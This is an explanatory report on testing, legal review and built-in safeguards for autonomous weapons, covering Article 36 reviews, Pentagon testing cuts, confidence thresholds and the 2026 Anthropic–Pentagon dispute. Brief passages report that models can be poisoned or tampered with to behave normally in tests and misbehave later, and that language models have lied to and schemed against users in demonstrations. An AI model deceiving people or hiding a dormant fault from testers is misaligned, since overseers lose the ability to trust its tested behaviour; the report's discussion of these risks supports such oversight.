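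CSIS's *Help Wanted*, an article by the defence analyst Carol Kuntz, gives an example of how a weapon could identify tanks correctly and still attack an ally's. Engineers train an algorithm to identify enemy tanks from data on Russian tanks, and it becomes very accurate. The military then uses it in an operation in which an ally drives Russian tanks. More trials against Russian tanks would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake is the assumption that a Russian tank is an enemy tank.

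Kuntz also describes "drift", in which the world comes to differ from the training examples. For instance, an airport might replace its radar with a type absent from the drone's training data. Rare events are another weakness, because training data contain few of them and they are often the dangerous ones.

The formula assumes that failures happen by chance, as when a component occasionally breaks, but in war an enemy looks for the weapon's mistakes. An enemy who discovers that a certain signal makes the drone turn towards a hospital can send that signal every time. The failure rate measured on the test range is then almost useless to the air force for predicting how often the drone will fail in combat.

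The number of incoming missiles can have a similar effect. Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 90% of the missiles fired at the areas it covers. Kuntz warns in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, her 2025 report for the same think tank, that any such defence will be overwhelmed if enough missiles arrive fast enough. Iron Dome's record against small attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a very large one.

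### Which soldier should the machine beat?

Testers need to know how often soldiers wrongly attack civilian objects before they can decide how many trials would show that a machine does better. If soldiers wrongly attack 2% of the civilian objects they meet, the machine must complete 149 trials without an error to show this with 95% confidence. If soldiers err only 0.5% of the time, it must complete 598.

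The evidence on human error consists largely of individual disasters. Schmitt and Thurnher recall that in 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was diving to attack, although the ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing. In 1994, American fighter pilots mistook two American helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, even after flying close to look at them. These cases show that trained people with good information can make terrible mistakes, but not how often they do, because nobody counted the similar encounters that ended well. Marta Bo likewise complains that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

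An army could collect some of the missing data by putting soldiers and machines through the same simulated encounters. The comparison would be imperfect, since soldiers in a simulator know that nobody will die. It would still be better than comparing a machine's test results with a general belief about how reliable soldiers are.

It would also prevent a common confusion between speed and accuracy. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, observes that algorithms can outperform people at identifying objects on a large scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy". A machine that has the same error rate as a soldier but examines a hundred times as many objects will make a hundred times as many mistakes.

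### Can engineers debug a neural network?

Corn's first reason for the higher standard was that experts should be able to "debug" a weapon's artificial intelligence and become far more certain of it than they could of a person. This is a reasonable hope for ordinary software. Suppose the drone compares each signal with a list, using rules that programmers wrote. If it attacks a weather radar, an engineer can follow the steps and find that someone entered too wide a frequency range for one of the missile radars. She can then correct the entry and rerun the tests.

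A neural network, by contrast, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusts bit by bit as the network processes examples. No single line of code makes it treat a weather radar as a target. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, contrasts neural networks with an autopilot, whose faults engineers can trace to its code. They can't do the same with the billions of connections in a large network.

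Researchers' tools can recover only part of what a network is computing. When engineers find a fault, they usually add examples of the case that went wrong and train the network further. Retraining changes settings throughout the network, so it can fix one error and introduce another elsewhere, and the engineers then have to test the whole network again.

Machines can also have the kind of hidden defect that Corn attributes to people. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, describes how an adversary could corrupt a model's training data so that it learns subtly wrong behaviour that is hard to detect afterwards. Someone could also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally during testing and misbehaves later. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced AI models, though that is not the same as finding them in a weapon. Even so, they undermine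 Corn's contrast between people and machines, because if someone has designed a fault to stay dormant during tests, 299 or even 299,000 perfect trials are no evidence that it is absent.

How much this matters depends on the software. A drone that matches signals against a written list is close to the machine Corn had in mind. A small network that sorts radar pulses is harder to inspect, but testers can cover most of the inputs it will receive. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, are the hardest case. Scharre writes that they fail in novel ways, are open to manipulation, and have lied to and schemed against users in demonstrations.

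Corn was right that people can test software in ways they can't test a sergeant. They can freeze it, copy it, run it through a million cases overnight and repeat any case exactly. The result applies to every identical copy, but those copies also share any defect. A defect in the drone's network would be in every drone the air force owns, whereas Robert Bales's defect was limited to one man.

Most of the assurance for neural networks has to come from trials. Without debugging, engineers have little reason to expect good behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

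### The Article 36 review

Test results have to reach somebody who can reject the weapon on legal grounds, and in Corn's scheme that happens through legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state.

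Schmitt and Thurnher explain that the drafters did not intend the words "some or all" to cover every weapon that could be misused. That reading would include all weapons, since even a rifle can be used to shoot a prisoner. The reviewer considers the use the state intends and does not have to imagine every possible abuse. She asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether its users can aim it at a military target, whether they can control its effects, and whether any treaty bans it.

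The difficult question for an autonomous weapon is usually whether it can be aimed. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, a weapon intended to attack people in cities must have sensors and software good enough to distinguish fighters from civilians. Without them, it is indiscriminate by nature and unlawful everywhere. A weapon intended for places without civilians doesn't need that ability, but its users must be able to keep it there, through a limited range or a programmed boundary. Arguably, they must also be able to limit its operating time, because few places stay free of civilians for long.

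Corn wants a broader review that also considers proportionality. Schmitt and Thurnher leave it out because it depends on the civilians and the military advantage present in each attack. Under Corn's approach, a lawyer would have to ask how many people usually live near the enemy's radars before approving the radar-hunting drone, a question she could skip under the narrower approach.

Either version needs evidence that lawyers can't produce themselves. Schmitt and Thurnher say reviewers will have to work closely with computer scientists and engineers to understand how they tested the weapon and measured its reliability. The 2012 directive required tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. It also required protection against tampering and controls that trained operators could readily understand.

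For the drone, a reviewer would want the statement of intended use, a description of the training data, and separate results for each type of civilian radar and each level of jamming. An overall accuracy figure would not be enough, because a drone with a 99% success rate might have all its failures at airports.

### How many states carry out reviews?

Probably few states review new weapons thoroughly. Corn wrote that "very few states" had a robust programme, although his source was an article from 2003. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews or report that they have carried them out, so the treaty provides no count of how many states conduct reviews.

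A fairly small number of countries made most conventional weapons. Corn suggests that buyers relied on these producers, perhaps assuming that a weapon used by the producer's own forces had already passed a legal review. But every state has to satisfy itself that a weapon is lawful. A buyer may have joined treaties that the producer rejected, or may want to use the weapon in a different place. A drone that an American lawyer approved for the open ocean could be a poor choice for a country whose only coast is lined with fishing villages.

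The United States is not a party to the 1977 Protocol, but Corn notes that it began reviewing weapons two years before the Protocol was adopted. American policy requires two reviews of an autonomous weapon, one before formal development and another before fielding. Schmitt and Thurnher think international law requires states outside the Protocol only to review a weapon before using it, while parties must start as early as possible. Early review is also practical, because changing a design costs less than abandoning a finished weapon.

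### When the software changes after approval

Schmitt and Thurnher write that a significant modification requires a new review, and they cite a US Air Force rule to the same effect. People can often see that a hardware change is significant, as with a new warhead. This can be harder with a neural network. An engineer might add a thousand pictures to the training data and consider it a minor update, but the change could alter how the weapon responds to something that none of the pictures show.

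Test results apply only to the version tested. If developers release an update every month and the state wants 299 new trials for each, it will need 3,588 trials a year. The state could run fewer trials by repeating only the tests that an update seems likely to affect, but for a neural network it would have to guess which tests those are.

A weapon that keeps learning in the field is even harder to review, because it changes without a released update and so there is no obvious time for a new review. The state could switch off learning before deployment, which preserves the value of the tests but stops the weapon from adapting to new enemy signals. It could also collect data in the field, train a separate copy at home, and review that copy before loading it into the weapons in the field. This is slower than letting the weapons learn during use, but it gives lawyers a fixed version to examine.

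A weapon's approval can become outdated even if its software never changes. For example, if a country at war moves its air-traffic control to mobile transmitters that resemble missile radars, a drone designed to attack those radars becomes more dangerous. A rule that requires a review only after a modification would not trigger one here. Retesting at regular intervals, or whenever the weapon moves to a new theatre of war, would be more likely to catch the problem.

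### Can the Pentagon measure accuracy?

The US military has more money for testing than any other, so it is a good place to look for methods that work. But Kuntz's report found that the Pentagon did not appear to be developing tools to predict how accurate its AI would be. It also found that errors in AI generally come from the training data, the algorithm or the way people interpret the results.

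Some programmes had excellent measurements, but Kuntz found no sign of measurements that worked across the whole department and could inform decisions in the field, in a command centre or in a war game. This gap matters most when the military joins systems together. Kuntz imagines a network that detects hundreds or thousands of enemy targets across a region, assigns a weapon to each, and fires. A commander cannot tell from good data on one drone how often the whole network will choose the wrong target.

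Kuntz used public information, so the Pentagon may have secret tools that the report missed. Kuntz thinks the United States needs such networks to deter China, but concludes that officials cannot responsibly authorise them until they can predict what the networks will do. The report proposes that selected combat commands and the Pentagon's AI office compete for a few years to build the tools, and that the defence secretary then choose the best. *Help Wanted* adds that current generative AI should not make final targeting or firing decisions, because it sometimes produces random errors.

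A year later, in August 2026, Shoker and Dorsey argued in *Testing the Limits* that the military was testing the wrong thing. Their article is about decision-support systems, which suggest targets to people, rather than weapons that attack by themselves. The companies that build the underlying models set most of their own safety tests, which don't cover international law or military targeting and usually measure a model's answers in calm, fixed conditions.

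Shoker and Dorsey want the model tested together with its data, the screen, the people using it, their chain of command and the speed at which they work. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to check a target from a list of 37,000. A model that does well on a benchmark might still lead to unlawful attacks in those conditions, because nobody has time to notice its errors.

This applies to autonomous weapons too, although the people are in different places. A test of the radar-hunting drone should include the analysts who update its list of signals and the officer who draws its permitted area, all working as fast as they would in a war. If testers load a perfect list themselves, they won't learn how often tired analysts include an airport's radar by mistake.

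Testers can also measure the wrong thing. Shoker and Dorsey describe a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% during an army exercise. They object that nobody has independently verified the figure, and that it measures time saved rather than accuracy. Judging whether the tool protects civilians would require knowing how many schools and shelters it missed.

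Much like Corn, they conclude that states should prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, instead of waiting for evidence of harm. They go further by applying this requirement to software that only advises people, so it would cover far more of what armies now use.

### Fewer testers and a review of the lawyers

The Pentagon has reduced its capacity to provide such proof. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees how the armed services test their weapons and assesses them independently of the people who want to buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require.

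The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since examined the results. The staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The group that oversees land warfare fell from 19 posts to four, and had recovered only to five. The office oversaw 173 weapons programmes in 2025, down from 265 in 2024, though GAO attributes the drop to several factors.

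Former officials disagree about how much the cuts matter. Some told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer, since the services still do their own testing. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the office in the first Trump administration, believed the cuts would prevent it from meeting its obligations to Congress and that the loss of contractors would make matters worse.

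The later evidence mostly supports Behler. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In August, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter to Hegseth complaining that his department had still provided no analysis to justify the change.

This weakens a check that Corn's scheme relies on, because a service that has spent years on a weapon has an interest in seeing it pass. It does not show that an unlawful weapon has reached the troops. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes and those on a faster acquisition route.

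The pressure to move quickly has grown. The defence website War on the Rocks reported that the Pentagon was shortening its evaluation of AI models to meet a 30-day deployment deadline. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of advanced AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or legal capacity. Thirty days is very little time to test a model in the conditions that Shoker and Dorsey describe.

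Military lawyers are also under pressure. Shoker and Dorsey write that Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the uniformed lawyers who advise American commanders. This is weaker evidence than the testing office's staffing figures, because a review may not lead to cuts and most of these lawyers do not examine new weapons. The losses are clearer at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, where staff numbers fell from about 40 to nine during 2025.

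Others expect the work to increase. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a May 2026 CNN report by Lyngaas, quotes two former military legal advisers. Cory Simpson thought the need for legal experts would grow at every stage, from buying a weapon to firing it. Gary Corn said that anyone who puts an autonomous system into operation needs a "confidence level" that it will stay within the law. Geoffrey Corn agrees, and under his rule a shortage of testers and lawyers should delay new weapons, because a weapon that nobody has had time to verify may not be fielded.

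## What can programmers build in for cases the weapon cannot judge?

Testing cannot cover everything a weapon will meet in a war, but developers can write rules for the cases it cannot judge. Most of these rules make the weapon hold its fire, and some make it refer the case to a person.

### Prohibitions, target lists and a rule to stop

The simplest rule is a list of things the weapon may never attack. Armed forces already keep no-strike lists of hospitals and similar places. In the Lieber Institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022), Camilla Cooper, who teaches operational law at the Norwegian Defence University College, suggests building such lists into autonomous weapons. The radar-hunting drone could carry the coordinates of every known airport and hospital and reject any dive that would end within 500 metres of one. Engineers can check a rule like this line by line. But it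 doesn't protect a field hospital that opened after the list was last updated, and it fails if jamming prevents the drone from determining its own position reliably.

Developers can also list what the weapon may attack and have it leave everything else alone. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, described a weapon of this kind to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. It flies to an area, switches on its seeker and checks images until it finds a Russian tank. Some Ukrainian drones may carry such a "target library" so they can finish an attack if jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometre.

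A list of permitted targets is usually safer than a list of prohibited ones, because the weapon will not attack something the programmers failed to foresee unless it mistakes that thing for a permitted target. The choice of target class therefore matters, since many civilians own pickup trucks but few own anything that looks like a tank. People are even harder to distinguish, because a fighter and a farmer may wear the same clothes. Cooper suggests that rules of engagement could allow attacks on people only when they are unambiguously attacking friendly forces. The weapon would then not attack many fighters whom a soldier could lawfully shoot.

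Every warhead has a known radius within which it is likely to cause harm. Cooper also wants the weapon to cancel the attack if unidentified people appear inside that radius after it has found its target. She would program it to attack only when the expected civilian harm is zero or very low. This is stricter than the law, which permits some civilian harm, but it removes the need for a proportionality judgment in the final seconds.

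The rule gives a weapon that is out of radio contact some way to break off an attack that has become unlawful. How much it helps depends on the sensors and the timing. If the drone can turn away only until three seconds before impact, it cannot spare a child who runs up to the radar two seconds before impact. It also cannot spare a family it cannot see inside a building. The rule would stop the drone from ever attacking a radar with its crew beside it, unless the software can recognise the crew as enemy soldiers. An enemy who learns of the rule could also protect radars with heated dummies.

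### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, combined many of these ideas in an early design funded by the US Army. His 2007 report *Governing Lethal Behavior* describes an "ethical governor", which he compared to the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. When the rest of the robot's software proposes a lethal action, the governor checks it before the weapon can fire.

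People write two kinds of rule for the check, based on LOAC and the rules of engagement. Prohibitions cover what the robot must not do, such as firing at a cultural site. Obligations cover what the mission requires, such as destroying a certain type of vehicle in a certain area. The governor permits an attack only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The robot therefore does not attack an object that fits none of the rules.

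If the proposed attack passes, the governor estimates the damage and searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that would do less harm to civilians. If every option would cause more harm than the target's military importance allows, the robot does not fire.

Arkin and two colleagues later tested a prototype in simulation. They based one scenario on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces did not fire on Taliban fighters who had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The governor blocked the simulated attack because its rules prohibited firing into a cemetery.

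The test showed that the logic worked when the facts were right, but the simulation supplied those facts. A real drone would have to determine from its sensors and maps that it was looking at a cemetery and that the people there were fighters. If its camera software mislabels a mourner as a fighter in an open field, the governor will apply all its rules correctly and still permit the attack.

Before a mission, Arkin's "responsibility adviser" would show the human operator what the robot was about to be authorised to do and require the operator to accept responsibility for it. If the operator later overrode the governor, the system would explain which rules the override affected and keep a record. This might make an operator reconsider, and it would help investigators afterwards, but it doesn't make the robot any better at recognising a mourner.

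Arkin also proposed a component, modelled on guilt, that would compare the damage the robot caused with the damage it had predicted. The more the actual damage exceeded the prediction, the more of the robot's weapons the component would disable for the rest of the mission. This could limit repeated errors, but only after at least one bad attack, and someone or something has to measure the damage.

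### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Arkin's governor requires each object to be identified, but modern recognition software usually gives a score instead of a plain answer. It might score one vehicle at 0.97 for "missile launcher" and another at 0.62. The programmer sets a threshold, and the weapon attacks only what scores above it. Below the threshold it abstains, either holding fire or referring the case to a person. Engineers call software that can abstain a selective classifier.

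An example shows how much depends on the threshold. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration. Suppose an area holds 50 lawful targets and 950 protected objects, such as civilian trucks and houses. With a loose threshold, the system flags 95% of the lawful targets and 2% of the protected objects. If it attacks everything it flags, the expected results are:

- attacks on lawful targets: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5
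- attacks on protected objects: 0.02 × 950 = 19

The system makes 66.5 attacks, of which 29% hit protected objects. It classifies almost 98% of the 1,000 objects correctly, but protected objects are so numerous that even a 2% error rate produces 19 unlawful targets.

If the programmers raise the threshold so that the system flags only 70% of the lawful targets and 0.2% of the protected objects, it makes 35 correct attacks and 1.9 wrong ones, and the share of attacks that are wrong falls to 5%.

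The strict setting also misses 12.5 lawful targets that the loose one would have hit. Programmers can recover some of them by keeping both thresholds. The weapon attacks what scores above the strict threshold, ignores what scores below the loose one, and refers everything in between to an operator. The operator then receives 29.6 cases, of which 12.5 are lawful targets and 17.1 are protected objects.

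The outcome now depends on the operator. Suppose she approves 90% of the lawful targets referred to her. If she also approves 30% of the protected objects, she adds about five wrong attacks, and the share of all attacks that are wrong rises to 13%. If she approves only 5% of the protected objects, that share is about 6%.

| Setting (invented figures) | Lawful targets attacked | Protected objects attacked | Wrong share of attacks |
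|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold, no referral | 47.5 | 19.0 | 29% |
| Strict threshold, no referral | 35.0 | 1.9 | 5% |
| Referral, person approves 30% of protected objects | 46.3 | 7.0 | 13% |
| Referral, person approves 5% of protected objects | 46.3 | 2.8 | 6% |

Referral lets the weapon attack 11 more lawful targets than the strict threshold alone. To keep the wrong share at 5%, though, the operator could approve no more than about 3.6% of the protected objects she sees. The software found these objects the hardest to tell from targets, and they may be hard for her too. How well real operators do is a question for research on human supervision. If jamming cuts the radio link and the weapon then holds fire, it performs as it would with the strict threshold alone.

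### What a confidence score is worth

Thresholds are useful only if the scores match how often the system is right. Engineers call such scores "calibrated". Nine in ten of the objects that a calibrated system scores at 0.9 for "missile launcher" are missile launchers.

A system can be well calibrated on a test range and badly calibrated in a war, simply because the mix of objects is different. The odds that a flagged object is a lawful target are the odds before the system looked at it, multiplied by how much more readily the system flags lawful targets than protected objects. At the loose threshold in the example, they are:

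(50 / 950) × (0.95 / 0.02) = 2.5 to 1

So about 71% of the flagged objects are lawful targets. Testers who used equal numbers of lawful targets and protected objects would start from odds of 1 to 1 and get 47.5 to 1, or 98%. If they programmed the weapon to report 98% confidence, that figure would be far too high for this area. Programmers can correct for this if they know roughly how many civilian objects are there, which is easier to estimate for a stretch of open sea than for a town whose residents are fleeing.

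Calibration alone doesn't make a system good at choosing which cases to refer. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), Rabanser and Papernot found that the usual methods of recalibrating a finished model do little to help it abstain in the right cases. These methods change the scores but rarely their order. If a bus scores higher than a missile launcher, any threshold low enough to attack the launcher will also attack the bus. Developers need a better way of scoring, perhaps with another sensor or different training data.

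Training can also discourage abstention. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that large language models guess because most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know". OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of factual questions. One declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong, while the other declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Both answered nearly the same share correctly. Answering factual questions is very different from targeting, but developers who reward a weapon's software only for finding targets would similarly encourage it to guess.

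### When the system is wrong and confident

The main weakness of abstention is that the weapon refers a case to the operator only if its software reports low confidence. In unfamiliar conditions, the software can give a high confidence score to something that was not in its training data. The weapon then does not refer the case, and the operator has no reason to think anything is wrong.

Suppose that 40 of the 950 protected objects in the example are a new type of water truck with a long tank on the back. None appeared in the training data, and the system identifies all 40 as missile launchers, with scores above the strict threshold. The weapon now attacks about 42 protected objects and 35 lawful targets, so more than half of its attacks are wrong. The operator receives 28.9 referrals instead of 29.6, because some of the water trucks would otherwise have been among the doubtful cases, and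 to her the system seems to be working slightly better than before.

Engineers try to catch such cases with a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection. Some checks look for low confidence, and others measure how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of its training data. Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither method measures whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Similarly, a network that has learned to recognise launchers by a long cylinder on a truck may confidently label a water truck a launcher. Yet the check might flag a real launcher covered in snow.

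A cruder safeguard is to limit the number of attacks. If planners expect about 37 attacks, programmers can make the weapons stop after 45 and wait for instructions. The cap works even if the software doesn't detect its own mistake, and in this example it would prevent about 32 of the 77 attacks. But the weapons would still strike around 24 protected objects before stopping. Programmers can prevent more errors by requiring two different kinds of sensor to identify the target, if the same object doesn't produce a false match on both. A water truck looks like a launcher on camera, but it does not transmit military radio signals.

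These weaknesses are worst in towns, where civilians most need protection, because towns contain more unfamiliar objects than the open sea. Cooper writes that the more complex the task or environment, the less a military can rely on autonomy. She thinks the Article 36 review should stop a system if developers or operators can no longer predict what it will do. Abstention can make a weapon safer if it is already fairly predictable, but it is a poor reason to use an unpredictable weapon in a city.

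### Why a good score does not settle proportionality

Even a perfect score would indicate only whether the object is a lawful target. Suppose the drone finds two missile radars and correctly scores both at 0.99. One stands in an empty field, and the other is beside a house where 12 people are sheltering. An attack on the second radar might be unlawful because of the danger to those people. Raising the threshold to 0.999 would not help, because the score does not measure that danger.

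The percentages in the threshold example have a similar limitation because they count objects rather than deaths. An empty shed and a full school bus each count as one wrong attack. A threshold that cuts wrong attacks from 19 to two could still result in more deaths if the two were on full buses and the 19 would have been on empty sheds.

Programmers can build in an estimate of how many civilians are nearby and a limit on that number. Arkin's governor also matched the estimated harm to the target's military importance, but people had to supply the scale of importance and decide how much harm each level would justify. Those choices could become outdated during a flight, for example if the enemy abandons an offensive that had made a radar important. Cooper thinks a computer cannot replace the commander's judgment of what an attack is worth and when the harm becomes excessive. Her limit of zero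 or very low harm avoids the need for that judgment in most attacks, but it also rules out some that a commander could lawfully order.

### The supplier's refusal

The company that supplies the software can also try to limit its use. In 2026 this led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

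Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that AI models were not yet reliable enough. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, added that the guardrails needed for fully autonomous weapons did not exist, although he called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. In an email that January, he said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its own models fail and were not meant to second-guess military operations.

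The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over lawful operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. A commander facing incoming missiles could hardly wait for an answer. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it.

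The two sides were closer on weapons than this suggests. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Horowitz thought that Anthropic was probably right about language models, but that the Pentagon wasn't asking to put them into such weapons. He pointed out that a model which runs only in a remote data centre can't control a weapon that has lost its data link. He also criticised the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knew exactly what Anthropic meant by it.

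The disagreement was therefore largely about who decides what is reliable enough. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is unlawful to use in a town, so a promise to make only "lawful use" of Claude should already prohibit that. But under the Pentagon's wording, the Pentagon alone would judge whether the software was good enough, while Anthropic wanted a contract that settled this in advance.

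### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk". He also barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The designation was made under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

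On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet a 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

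The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not require a bad motive because, in its view, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the judges did not think the Pentagon could be expected to keep using old versions indefinitely. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

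Judge Karen Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Both rulings remained in effect after the September decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*,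 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### What a supplier can prevent

Judge Lin's findings show that a contract limit can do little by itself. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The version for national security users had a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If an officer had used Claude to select targets for an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might not have known until the press reported it.

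A supplier could instead train the model to refuse such requests. That would work without human monitoring, but it is harder to defend under the appeals court's ruling. The majority was concerned that a supplier might design a product to deny the military some function, and a trained refusal does that. If the ruling stands, a company that builds in a refusal the Pentagon has not agreed to may risk exclusion, even if it discloses the refusal and has good evidence that the model is unreliable. This discourages suppliers from adding the kind of abstention that Arkin and Cooper wanted in weapons.

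The Pentagon can also change suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. By refusing, Anthropic kept its own model out of a use it considered unsafe, but it could not stop the Pentagon from asking another company.

Shoker and Dorsey object that the prohibition was too narrow. They call such company "red lines" a remarkably low bar, because the lines concern weapons that attack with no human involvement, while the same companies help build software that finds and ranks targets for people to approve. A clause against fully autonomous weapons does not apply if an officer approves a list of targets Claude suggested, however quickly she approves it.

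The refusal did give the public an informed warning about reliability, from people who had tested the model and stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. That is useful now that the Pentagon has fewer testers of its own. But a supplier's warning can become outdated within months as models improve.

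## What can a commander settle before launch?

A weapon that has passed its legal review can still be unlawful to use in some places. The commander who receives it usually chooses where it will operate, for how long and against what. These restrictions, called employment limits, can reduce the need for judgments that the weapon would make badly.

### The same weapon in the desert and on the road

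Schmitt and Thurnher make the boldest claim for such limits, arguing that it is lawful to use even an autonomous weapon that is "completely incapable" of distinguishing civilians from combatants, as long as there are no civilians in the area. Their examples are attacking a tank formation in a remote desert and launching such a weapon from a warship on the high seas, far from any shipping route. Using the same weapon along a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful.

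They compare it to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit a chosen target in a city, so firing it at cities was unlawful, even though they contained military objectives. But Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in open desert, and some Scuds did hit very large military bases without seriously endangering civilians.

The argument depends entirely on the area being empty, which a commander can't simply assume. The duty to take precautions requires her to send a reconnaissance drone first if she can spare one and it could narrow down where the enemy is. If the weapon has sensors that can tell military aircraft from civilian ones, she must switch them on wherever airliners might fly.

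### From the target list to the approving officer

Camilla Cooper's article for the Lieber Institute builds employment limits out of procedures that armed forces already use to control soldiers and pilots. Suppose a commander wants to send the radar-hunting drone ahead of a group of friendly aircraft. Her staff choose an area of open country 20 kilometres long and 10 wide, and a period of two hours. (These figures, and the others for this mission, are invented.)

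The commander starts with the target list, which contains two types of missile-guidance radar. A no-strike list covers a nearby airport and hospital. People have already decided that every radar of these two types is a military objective, so that decision isn't left to the drone.

Approving targets before launch is safe for equipment that only armies use, but riskier for objects that are lawful targets only for a while. Cooper's example is a bridge, which may become a military objective because the enemy is expected to cross it at a certain time. Bridges far from any fighting may not be lawful targets. She would therefore put an expiry time on the approval and restrict it to a particular area.

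The rules of engagement can narrow the list further. The commander might allow the drone to attack only transmitting radars, never people or ordinary vehicles. The drone then doesn't need to recognize surrender, although a crew that surrendered without switching off its radar would still be in danger.

The drone can't judge whether the situation has changed, such as when the front has moved or a ceasefire has begun, so the commander limits its use to the period and area for which she trusts her information. American policy requires a weapon that can't finish within those limits to stop the attack or get instructions from a person.

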